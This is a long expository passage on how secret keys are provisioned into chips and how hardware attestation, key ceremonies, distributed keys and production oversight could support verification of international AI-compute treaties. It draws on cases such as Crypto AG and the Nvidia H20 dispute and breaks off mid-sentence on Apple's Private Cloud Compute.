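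Card-payment terminals need secret keys to encrypt customers' PINs, and specialised facilities inject these keys into terminals in large numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, sets the rules. Staff bring a key to the facility in separate components, none of which reveals anything about the full key, and load them under dual control. Every terminal must have its own keys, so that one compromised terminal does not expose the rest. The facility must also keep logs and control access to the injection rooms, and assessors check whether it follows the rules.

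A chip manufacturer's issuer key resembles a certification authority's key because it is a single valuable key that signs certificates. The secrets a factory injects into devices resemble payment-terminal keys. The payment rules are therefore a closer model for most of a chip factory than a root-key ceremony is. Requiring every device to have its own key, and checking that it does, would have caught the shared keys on Estonia's identity cards. But assessors visit only from time to time, so an employee can copy keys between visits.

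### Does a witnessed ceremony prove that the key is secret?

A key ceremony proves that the people in the room followed the script, as far as the witnesses could see. It also ties the published key to a particular device and day. It cannot prove that the key is secret, because secrecy depends on several things that no witness can see.

A key ceremony cannot prove that the HSM is trustworthy. When a new HSM arrives, IANA's staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with figures that the manufacturer sent separately. This check can reveal a swap in transit, but not a malicious circuit built in by the manufacturer or its chip supplier. IANA also requires HSMs to have a recognised security certification, but the testing laboratory certifies the model, and nobody opens the particular unit to check that it matches.

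Witnesses also cannot judge whether the key was unpredictable, because a rigged random number generator is as hard to spot in an HSM as in any other chip. Instead of generating a key, a rigged HSM could return one that its manufacturer had chosen years before, so a copy would already exist when the ceremony began. Honest manufacturers make mistakes too. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) points out that security chips with defective random number generators have reached production.

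IANA deliberately copies every new root key, making two backups for each facility plus the working copies in the HSMs. The useful claim is therefore that every copy is accounted for. The evidence is sealed bags, safe logs and a yearly inventory in which each recovery holder proves that they still have their share. This inventory cannot show that nobody else has read the share. IANA's rule on couriers is right to treat a gap in the evidence as a compromise without waiting for proof of theft.

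An HSM could also leak the key through its signatures, in full view of the witnesses. The present root key uses an RSA method in which a given key and message always produce the same signature, so the HSM has no freedom to hide anything in it. But Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the next key in 2027 for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. Each ECDSA signature normally needs a fresh secret number k. With h as the hash of the message and r and s as the two published halves of the signature:

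private key = (s × k − h) / r

Each ECDSA signature uses a secret number, k, and anyone who can predict k for one signature can calculate the private key. A malicious HSM could choose values of k that look random to everyone except its designer. Some versions of ECDSA derive k from the private key and the message, but witnesses who don't know the key cannot check that the HSM did so.

Despite these gaps, a key ceremony gives strong protection against insiders at the organisation that holds it. A single employee with access to the HSM, who might otherwise be able to copy or misuse the key, needs several accomplices from different organisations or a way to corrupt the HSM before it arrives. The ceremony gives only weak protection against the HSM's supplier, or against a state that can compel the supplier.

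### Spreading the key over untrusted chips

Mavroudis and colleagues reply to the problem of the dishonest HSM with a design called Myst. They accept that some of its chips may be malicious and that nobody can tell which. Myst combines chips from different suppliers so that no chip ever has the whole key. It generates a key as follows:

1. Each chip picks its own random secret number and calculates a matching public value. Nobody can feasibly work back from the public value to the secret.
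2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public value.
3. Once every chip has all the hashes, they exchange the public values themselves.
4. Adding the public values gives the group's public key. The private key is the sum of the secret numbers, and no chip ever calculates it.

With the small numbers used above, three chips might generate 4, 9 and 3, which add up to 16 and give a private key of 5 modulo 11. If the first two chips are malicious, combining their numbers still leaves all 11 keys possible, because the third number could be anything. One good random number generator is therefore enough to make the key unpredictable.

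The hashes in step 2 stop a malicious chip from choosing its public value after receiving the others. Without them, the chip could subtract the other public values from the public value of a key it already held. The sum in step 4 would then be that key's public value.

Myst signs with a distributed scheme based on Schnorr signatures. Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype board with 120 tamper-resistant chips and measured a computational overhead of under 1% for signing and decryption. So speed is no obstacle to spreading a root key over many chips, especially since a root key is rarely used to sign.

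They estimate the benefit of adding suppliers with a simple formula. If each of k chips has an independent chance p of being compromised:

chance that the key is safe = 1 − pᵏ

With p at 10%, one chip gives 90% and three give 99.9%, while the cost only triples. As with the officers, the result depends on independence, which the prototype's speed does not demonstrate. If there is a 2% chance that one intelligence agency has compromised all the suppliers, or that they all use the same faulty component, adding chips cannot raise the figure above 98%.

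Myst has other assumptions that matter at least as much:

- At least one chip in the group must be honest, or the compromised chips must answer to rivals who do not cooperate.
- The operator must choose the chips and set up the device properly.
- The software on the chips must be free of backdoors. A program that leaked each chip's share would defeat the design however varied the hardware was.

The design therefore moves trust from the chip makers to the operator and the programmers. This is an improvement because outsiders can read source code more easily than silicon. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest security audits, public code and reproducible builds. The operator remains a problem when it is the party under suspicion, so states might prefer a joint ceremony to which each brings its own chips.

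Every chip in a Myst group has to take part in signing, so a single broken or malicious chip can stop it. The design allows a key to be shared with a second group of chips, which can serve as a backup. Many existing devices check RSA or ECDSA signatures, so a manufacturer could not use Myst's Schnorr scheme for them. Threshold methods for ECDSA exist but are more complicated.

### One root key and millions of chips

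A root-key ceremony occupies nine or more people for one key. A factory that provisions a million chips a year, running day and night, finishes a chip about every 32 seconds, and each chip goes through several steps that can fail. The important operations also happen inside the chip, on a cable or in a server, where an observer on the factory floor cannot see them. Auditing therefore has to rely on logs from the same equipment the auditor is supposed to check.

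Applying Myst to every chip would not solve this. A manufacturer can afford a board of 120 chips for its root key, but a device secret has to fit in a small part of one chip from one foundry, so no second supplier can provide an honest share.

DNSSEC has the same division between ceremony and routine work. IANA uses the root key in a quarterly ceremony, and Verisign signs the records with operational keys without one. But the root key's signatures on those keys last 21 days each and may not extend more than 180 days ahead, so a stolen operational key becomes useless within months even if nobody notices the theft. The signed records are also public, so outsiders have a chance to spot false ones.

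A chip manufacturer's issuer key, by contrast, signs certificates that can outlast the chip and that manufacturers do not usually publish. A witness to the manufacturer's root ceremony could confirm which issuer key the root key certified, but not how many certificates that issuer key later signed or whether each one belonged to a real chip.

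## Can rival states rely on a manufacturer's certificate?

A state that accepts a chip's attestation report as treaty evidence relies on the manufacturer, because the manufacturer certified the key behind the report. The case for accepting such reports rests on four premises:

1. Only the chip knows its attestation key.
2. The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips with the correct settings.
3. The manufacturer signs only firmware that the treaty parties have agreed on.
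4. If any of this fails, the verifier finds out in time to act.

If all four conditions hold, a valid report is good evidence that a particular chip is in the reported state. It provides no evidence about chips that send no report, and a list of firmware hashes does not show which AI model a chip is training.

### Objections to the four premises

The factory may have kept a copy of a chip's key, or the data centre's owner may have extracted it. A chip can generate its own secret, and a state would have to repeat the extraction for every identity it wants to fake. These obstacles would stop most thieves, but they only add work for a state with thousands of technicians, and outsiders cannot confirm that the chip did generate its secret.

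The premise that every certified key belongs to a real chip depends on the manufacturer's records, since the manufacturer's HSM can certify a key that belongs to no chip. The parties could jointly oversee and agree on a list of the chips' public keys as they leave the factory, then reject any certificate for an unlisted key. This premise is probably the easiest to secure, since it requires accurate records more than secrecy, but securing it is much harder for chips already sold.

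A firmware signature shows who approved the code but not what the code does. Even if nobody steals the signing key, the manufacturer could sign firmware that sends false reports. Comparing the reported hash with an approved one helps only if each party can read the source code and compile it to the same hash. The boot ROM must also measure the firmware accurately, and it too comes from the manufacturer.

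The last premise is the weakest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warnings before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. A forbidden training run might take a few months, but manufacturers released PC firmware with test Platform Keys for at least 12 years, and about seven years passed before Google reported AMD's use of a published key. Inspectors or informants might discover a stolen key sooner, but then the warning would come from them, not from attestation.

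The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. But the premises are not independent, because the same manufacturer protects the secrets, issues the certificates and signs the firmware. Whoever controls the manufacturer can therefore make three of the premises false at once.

### When the manufacturer's government is a treaty party

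Nvidia and AMD are American AI chip makers, and Huawei is a Chinese one. Under a treaty between the two countries, China would have to accept Nvidia's certificates for chips in American data centres, and the United States Huawei's for chips in Chinese ones. Each government has legal power over the company that would vouch for its compliance.

In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, which would have required Apple to write and sign special software. Apple refused, and the government withdrew its request in March after it found another way in, so the courts never settled whether it could force Apple to sign. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Apple was able to fight its order publicly, but a treaty partner might never learn of an order issued in secret.

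| What the government obtains | Use in faking its own compliance | Use against another party |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on altered firmware | Its chips do forbidden work but report the agreed hashes, if the altered code controls the measurements | Chips abroad accept firmware that leaks data or stops working |
| Copies of device secrets | Other computers answer for its chips | It forges reports that make the other party seem to be cheating |
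| Extra certificates | Invented chips replace real ones that it has moved to a secret site | It invents chips and claims that the other party hid them |
| Control of the revocation service | A chip that should fail continues to pass | Genuine chips fail their checks |

A signature alone does not give a government control of chips abroad. Somebody has to deliver the firmware, and a foreign operator can refuse updates or keep its machines offline. Caliptra can also require the owner's signature on the same firmware image. These defences do not help against a backdoor already in the chip when the owner bought it.

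### Sandia's work on a nuclear test ban

Cryptographers met much the same problem in the 1970s. Under a proposed nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union would have buried seismic sensors in each other's territory to detect underground explosions. Adleman and Rivest (1978) describe the conflict in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*. The host country could replace a sensor's data with a false record of calm ground. If the monitoring country encrypted the data to prevent this, the host could no longer tell whether the sensor was also spying.

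Under one proposal, the United States would have given the Soviet Union each month's key at the end of the month, so it could check that month's messages. A month's delay was apparently too long, and more frequent exchanges would have made the keys too hard to manage. Public-key cryptography was a better solution. The sensor would hold a secret encoding key, and both countries would have the matching decoding key, so the Soviet Union could read every message but not write one. Adleman and Rivest thought the idea might have come from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

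In this scheme the United States generates both keys, so it could keep a copy of the encoding key and fabricate a record of a Soviet test. A third country shown the record could not tell who had made it. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge a record undetectably unless all the parties conspire, and none of the data has to be secret. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication for monitoring systems shared by many countries.

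Simmons called his result a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor was sound and that cheating could occur only in the data. That assumption is not justified for AI chips. A report could carry two signatures, one from the manufacturer's key and one from a module supplied by the rival state, but both keys would be in the host's building, where the host could try to extract them. Seismic data can also be checked against recordings of the same explosion from stations in other countries, whereas no distant instrument records which firmware a chip is running.

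### Hidden messages in signatures

A signature can carry a secret even if the host can read every message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts with a simple example in which a sensor has two encoding keys, and the public key decodes the output of either one to the same message. The host sees only the expected message, but a receiver who knows both encoding keys can tell which one the sensor used, and so learns one hidden bit.

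Some signature methods leave room for much more. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a private key u and picks a random number r for each signature. It calculates x from r in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, then finds the y that satisfies:

message = u × x + r × y

The signer publishes x and y. It can use a hidden message as r, and anyone who knows u can then solve the equation for it. In a small example that uses remainders after division by 10, let u be 8 and the hidden message be 9, which gives an x of 6. To sign the open message 5, the signer publishes 6 and 3:

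8 × 6 + 9 × 3 = 75 → 5

The receiver subtracts 8 × 6 from 5 and gets −43, which is equivalent to 7 modulo 10. The hidden message is 9, the only digit whose product with 3 ends in 7. The signature looks normal to everyone else. Simmons showed that the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify any one silo. The mathematics does not depend on this background story, which a reader who knew about Cold War missiles doubted, according to ScienceBlogs (2018). ScienceBlogs also reports that the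 NSA thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice.

A country that hosts AI chips could also worry that attestation reports carry hidden data in their signatures. If 100,000 chips each sent one report an hour, and each signature hid 384 bits, the chips could leak about 115 megabytes a day. That is far too slow for copying a large AI model but more than enough for passwords or a description of how a company trains its models. Anyone reading the hidden data would need the chips' private keys, which a manufacturer might have kept. A signature method that uses no random number, such as the one IANA uses for the DNS root, closes this channel.

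### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments, and for decades its secret owners could read what many customers sent. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, each took half of the company on 12 June 1970. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994. It continued the operation until 2018, when it sold the company's assets, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald.

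DW reports that more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines and that even the company's employees did not know who owned it. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman who had no idea that his products were rigged. The customers included South American dictatorships that used the machines in Operation Condor, their joint campaign of repression, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020).

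The owners planned for customers who tested the machines. *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, another Washington Post reprint in The News International, quotes the BND's internal history on rigged algorithms. The algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if somebody found the flaw, easy to pass off as a mistake. Customers could therefore learn little from their tests about whether a machine was safe.

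Buying from a neutral country did not help either. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and it later benefited from the arrangement. The Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019, according to the parliamentary findings reported by SecurityWeek. The Swiss Parliament (2020) also criticised the intelligence service for playing down the case even then. A treaty that moved chip certification to a neutral company would need a way to check who controlled that company.

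The Crypto AG case shows that a supplier can deceive governments for almost 50 years. The company weakened encryption and did not forge reports, so the case does not show that any chip manufacturer has done the same. According to DW, the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. They had the most to fear from an American-controlled supplier, and they would be the hardest to persuade in an AI treaty.

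### Forged reports and hijacked commands

Some proposals would have chips enforce a treaty as well as report on compliance. The two functions need different protection because they have different attackers. The chip's owner might forge reports to hide a violation, while an outsider might hijack the enforcement commands to shut down or restrict chips whose owners have followed the rules.

An owner risks less by accepting a chip that only reports, because the chip cannot be switched off through its reporting function. Enforcement requires the chip to accept someone's commands. If only the manufacturer can sign those commands, the manufacturer's government could shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. A state might tolerate some risk of false reports from a rival but refuse any risk of losing its own computing power.

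*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. Anyone could audit the design, and all parties would monitor the supply chain. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secrets. The circuit that erases them would be separate from the processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

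The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A quorum stops one state from imposing a new rule, but it creates a problem if chips need regular permission to keep working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it receives a firmware update, for example every three months. If two rivals both had to sign each update, either could stop all the chips by refusing. A treaty could avoid this by letting the old rules continue when the parties disagree, though the chips might then miss security fixes.

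### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American specialists that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

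Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its security chief published a post that also rejected building in "kill switches", arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. China does not appear to have published technical evidence for its allegation, which remains unproven. Nvidia's denial is hard to check too, because outsiders cannot inspect the chips' full design. The Chinese and US governments both had commercial and political reasons to care whether Chinese companies bought American chips.

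The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install.

Such systems usually measure how quickly a chip answers a server at a known place. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so:

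distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. But an owner who extracts the chip's private key can put it on a computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the protection of this key the main security issue. It also notes that the method only needs to reveal a chip's general location, which might make it easier for a host to accept.

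Location checks are a form of verification and do not by themselves let anyone disable a chip. The H20 dispute suggests that a host may not believe a foreign chip is limited to such checks. Proving that it is would require an open design of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose, and a way to check that the chips match it.

### Attestation alongside other evidence

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. Only two depend on special features in the chips, which would track the chips' location or report unauthorised use. Three involve inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. A state can use the other five without the suspected country's permission.

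| Method that needs no permission | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Heat or cooling equipment at an undeclared data centre | Build underground, or release the heat into a lake |
| Energy monitoring | Power use that the declared chips cannot explain | Put the data centre in a power plant |
| Customs data | Chip imports that no declared site received | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
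| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites or forbidden work | Let very few people know |

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. Location tracking and chip-based reporting would both fail if the owner extracted the chip's key, so a treaty should not treat them as two independent safeguards. Inspections and satellite images do not depend on that key.

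Experience with nuclear treaties supports using several verification methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three types of treaty. These systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

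Under earlier, weaker nuclear safeguards, international inspectors concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Attestation has the same weakness because only declared chips send reports. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres later.

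Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties. States have accepted intrusive checks before, such as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of using chips for verification would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check the hardware, which do not yet exist. Baker also expects that inspectors would have to confirm that the verification features are present and intact, so attestation would add to their work at first.

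Scher and Thiergart think that many agreements could be verified even at short notice if there is strong political will, but that most of the methods they examine need years of research first. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design can work, though they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

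These positions conflict less than they seem, because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the data connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without trusting a key inside the chip.

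Attestation could already help in such a system by flagging declared chips that stop reporting, run unexpected firmware or share an identity. Inspectors could treat a failed check as a reason to visit, but they should not yet skip a visit because a check passed, since the owner may be able to forge the result. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. A limited AI agreement could start the same way, with inspectors comparing the chips' reports with what they find on site before any party relied on the reports alone.

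## Validating provisioning before a treaty relies on attestation

Before treaty parties rely on attestation, they would have to check how the chips got their keys and settings, and they can do much of that only during manufacture. The most detailed published plan concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), the sealed enclosures with a second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. Two companion reports develop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states would oversee production, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the hardware.

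### Production oversight for flexHEGs

A flexHEG's second processor, called the guarantee processor, monitors the AI chip and signs claims about its work. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body, the member states or both oversee its production:

1. Manufacturing equipment works only on the agreed design, as far as this is feasible. To make anything else, the factory needs authorisation from the international body's representative.
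2. Cameras and resident observers watch every site, for example with one person from each major bloc present at all times. Factory staff undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.
3. Someone other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor. A random draw decides which testing site receives which chips.
4. Devices travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
5. Inspectors take a random sample of the finished devices, for example 1 in 1,000. They send these devices unexpected inputs, tamper with them to see whether they disable themselves, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the design.
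6. Each customer receives a random selection of devices, so a saboteur cannot arrange to buy a whole compromised batch.

Aarne and Petrie would publish the entire procedure. The states most likely to cheat would take part in the oversight and know how it works, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent critics. They would also invite teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the procedure, and would reward those that succeed.

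They argue that an attacker would have to alter the equipment unnoticed, get the random draw to send the bad batch to a testing site he controls, and hope that the final sample misses it. They conclude that even an imperfect version of this oversight would probably make the factory harder to attack than the finished devices. This is convincing for altered chips but not for copied secrets, because someone who copies keys from a factory server leaves the equipment, the chips and the test results unchanged.

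The draws also need a source of randomness that no party controls. The parties could use Myst's method of exchanging hashes of random numbers before revealing the numbers themselves, and use the sum of the numbers to determine the draw.

### Parallel parts and shared control of updates

If rival blocs cannot agree on one trusted processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two in each device. Each bloc would design and make one to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

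The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection, perhaps inside two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie think the project could survive a rise in security costs from, say, 5% to 10%. They also describe a version with three processors and a two-out-of-three vote, but warn that extra processors may make sabotage easier, since a single compromised one might disrupt the chip.

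Comparing outputs is harder when the processors sign reports, because two processors that generate their own secrets produce different signatures for the same statement. If they share one secret so that the signatures match, each bloc's processor contains a key that the other bloc's reports depend on. It is probably better to compare only the decisions, let each processor sign with its own key, and have the verifier require both signatures. Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details of combining the processors for later work.

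They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. The maker then has a strong incentive to build an enclosure that the chip's owner can't open. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor because a hidden flaw in that processor could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Several states would share control of the processor's firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the processor accepts an update only if at least k of n authorised parties have signed it. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approving state to sign a change to the rules, but lets a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. The assembly plant installs the states' public keys in each processor, so it could repeat the PKfail mistake and ship devices that trust the wrong key.

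Even with shared signing, if one state's signature is enough for an extension, that state could publicly approve a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that a hidden signature would leave a gap in the numbering. But Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a key did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. A single unrecorded copy of the key would therefore defeat this safeguard.

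### The missing procedure for device keys

Neither flexHEG report appears to specify how a device gets its own signing key. Aarne and Petrie list no production step for generating or certifying that key. Petrie and Aarne require a secure random number generator in the guarantee processor and list theft of authorisation keys as a threat, but they don't say who starts the key generation, who collects the public key, or who holds the issuer key.

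One possible source for the secret would affect the order of production. A physically unclonable function could measure the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, and the processor would derive its key from the result. Opening the enclosure would change the mesh and destroy the key. But the key would not exist until the enclosure was closed, so observers would need to be at the assembly plant, rather than the chip factory, to witness its creation.

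Apple describes a more definite procedure for consumer devices in its support documentation. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, generates the identity key. Apple collects the public key during manufacturing, and its servers issue a certificate for it. This is sound if one trusts Apple, but rival states would also need to confirm that the private key never left the chip.

### Eight stages to check

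The table combines the flexHEG proposals with checks that would have caught documented failures. "Inferred" marks a check that neither flexHEG report specifies.

| Stage | Evidence | Who could inspect it | Failure it would have caught | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and boot ROM | Circuit description, ROM source code, images of sampled chips | Cryptographers and chip engineers from each party | EntrySign, BadFuse | Aarne and Petrie; ROM source code inferred |
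| Root-key generation | Recorded ceremony; list of the public keys that each boot stage accepts | Witnesses from each party | PKfail | Inferred |
| Device-secret generation | Circuit path from the random number generator to the fuses; test programs and network connections | Engineers stationed at the factory | Shared keys on Estonian identity cards | Inferred |
| Fuse settings and locks | Settings read from finished chips; attempts to change them | Testers independent of the manufacturer | Apple's manufacturing mode, unconfigured Platform Secure Boot, BadFuse | Independent testing from Aarne and Petrie; specific tests inferred |
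| Certificate issue | Public keys, HSM log, count of chips | Resident observers; later, anyone with the list | Duplicate and corrupted keys on Estonian identity cards | Separate key lists from Petrie and Aarne; count inferred |
| Firmware signing | Signatures from several states; source code that compiles to the signed hash; records of where each key is stored | Engineers from each state | MSI, LC/FC and Clevo leaks | Signatures from Petrie and Aarne; the rest inferred |
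| Repair and scrap | Device registry, log of repair tokens, witnessed destruction | Inspectors at repair and destruction sites | None of the documented cases | Registry and destruction from Aarne and Petrie; token log inferred |
| Revocation | Trial revocation of a firmware key and a device certificate | Every verifier | Boot Guard's irreplaceable keys | Inferred |

A design review has to examine the reasons for each choice as well as the finished circuit. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If rival states had to justify every design choice to each other, such a weakness would be harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie think existing open designs may be good enough for the processor and its software, but they expect states to need a new joint design for the enclosure, because engineers have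 fewer formal methods for proving that a physical barrier works.

The design's owner must also be willing to disclose it. Petrie and Aarne favour a separate guarantee processor partly because its designers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. The root of trust in Nvidia's H100 is part of a proprietary chip, so Nvidia would have to give a rival state's engineers access to part of its most valuable product. Nvidia might refuse, or the US government might forbid it.

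Testers should check fuses by attempting operations the chip should refuse, since normal operation does not reveal an open lock. On a few sampled chips, they should try to write to each locked group of fuses, send factory commands in the production state, and start firmware signed with a test key. They should also fill every blank key slot and see what the ROM does. If AMD's customers had been able to run that last test, they could have found the undocumented slot for a second root key in Milan processors.

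A repaired chip needs almost the same scrutiny as a new one, because the repair state exposes most of its circuits. Aarne and Petrie propose that devices log when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain any gaps to inspectors. They would send failed devices to a trusted site for destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report a chip as broken, keep it, and use it for forbidden work or to practice extracting keys.

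A trial revocation takes little effort and would reveal a lot; a PC with Boot Guard would have failed one immediately. Before shipping in volume, the manufacturer would revoke one firmware key on a few boards and one device certificate in its online service. Each treaty party would then confirm that the boards refuse the old firmware and that its own verifier rejects the certificate, even if someone replays an earlier response from the service.

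### How many bad chips a sample would find

Suppose that inspectors examine each finished device with probability p, and that n of the devices are bad. One bad device escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of examining at least one bad device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the probability that the sample contains no bad device. Their example is correct. At their suggested sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, inspectors have a 63% chance of finding at least one device in a compromised batch of 1,000.

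| Bad devices | Chance of catching one at 1 in 1,000 | Sampling rate for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The formula doesn't include fleet size, but inspecting the same share of a larger fleet costs more. At a rate of 3%, a fleet of 100,000 devices requires 3,000 inspections, and detailed imaging can destroy a chip. Aarne and Petrie would therefore do the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample, which lowers p for any defect that only imaging reveals.

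The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a bad device whenever they examine one. If they recognise it with probability d, p becomes p × d. If d is 50%, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%. d is close to zero for a backdoor in the agreed design itself, because every chip matches the drawings.

Whether sampling 1 in 1,000 devices is enough depends on what the cheater wants. Aarne and Petrie think a state would need many compromised devices to evade limits on AI development, but perhaps only one to steal a powerful model. Sampling is a reasonable defence against large-scale evasion, particularly because a state that cheats in several batches risks detection each time. It offers almost no protection against model theft, because the chance of picking the one compromised device is 0.1%.

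Sampling can't detect a copied issuer key. The thief uses the key to certify chips that don't exist, while every chip from the factory is genuine. No device in the fleet is bad, so the formula gives zero for any p, even if inspectors take apart every device. For the same reason, sampling can't detect copied device secrets.

### Joint keys and certificate counts

The parties could protect the issuer key by generating it jointly on hardware that each of them brings, as in Myst. This addresses the worry that the manufacturer made a copy for its government. They would have to do this before the key signs its first certificate, because splitting an existing key leaves any earlier copies intact.

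The parties could then use threshold signing, so that each certificate needs the cooperation of several of them. If any two of the manufacturer, its government and the rival state were enough to sign, the manufacturer and its government could still certify chips that do not exist. The rival therefore has to take part in every signature. Because it could then stop production by refusing, the treaty would need a rule for that case, such as letting the chips ship uncertified and placing them under inspection.

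A signer also needs evidence that each request comes from a real chip. No official can examine requests that arrive every half minute, so a machine would have to approve them. If the manufacturer's server supplies the requests, the rival's machine will sign whatever the server sends. Each party could instead connect its own reader to the test socket, get the public key directly from the chip, and sign only that key. Each party's engineers would need access to the production line and permission to inspect the wiring.

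The parties could then compare the certificates with the chips:

certificates issued = chips delivered + chips in stock + chips destroyed

For example, suppose a factory has delivered 100,000 chips, has none left in stock, and has destroyed 1,000 certified chips that failed a later test. It should have issued 101,000 certificates. If the log lists 101,040, then 40 certificates have no known chip. They could belong to chips that do not exist or to real ones that somebody stole. With threshold signing, each party keeps its own log of the signatures it took part in, so the manufacturer cannot hide certificates by editing its records.

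Petrie and Aarne suggest a related safeguard for the lists of device keys that flexHEGs use to recognise each other. Every party that monitors production would publish its own list. Outsiders could then compare the lists, and a key that appeared in some but was missing from others would need an explanation.

Counting would not catch a dishonest employee who certified a key from a laptop in place of a real chip's key, because the totals would still agree. The parties could catch this by challenging every chip on delivery, since the real chip would have no matching certificate. But a copied device secret would pass the count, the search for duplicates and the challenge.

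For chips already in use, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and existing government registers. They expect it to cover most chips, since a few large companies own the vast majority, but acknowledge that governments could pressure companies to falsify records. Adding each chip's public key to the census would prevent anyone from claiming nonexistent chips afterwards.

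### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a similar process for its own servers. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and Apple promises that not even its own staff can read them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets the goal that nobody should be able to target a particular user without trying to break into the whole system, even if they can tamper with servers in the supply chain.

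In a statement quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*, Apple says that at the factory it lists each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare data about it from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the teams.

Apple (2026) describes how the servers, which it calls nodes, then get their certificates:

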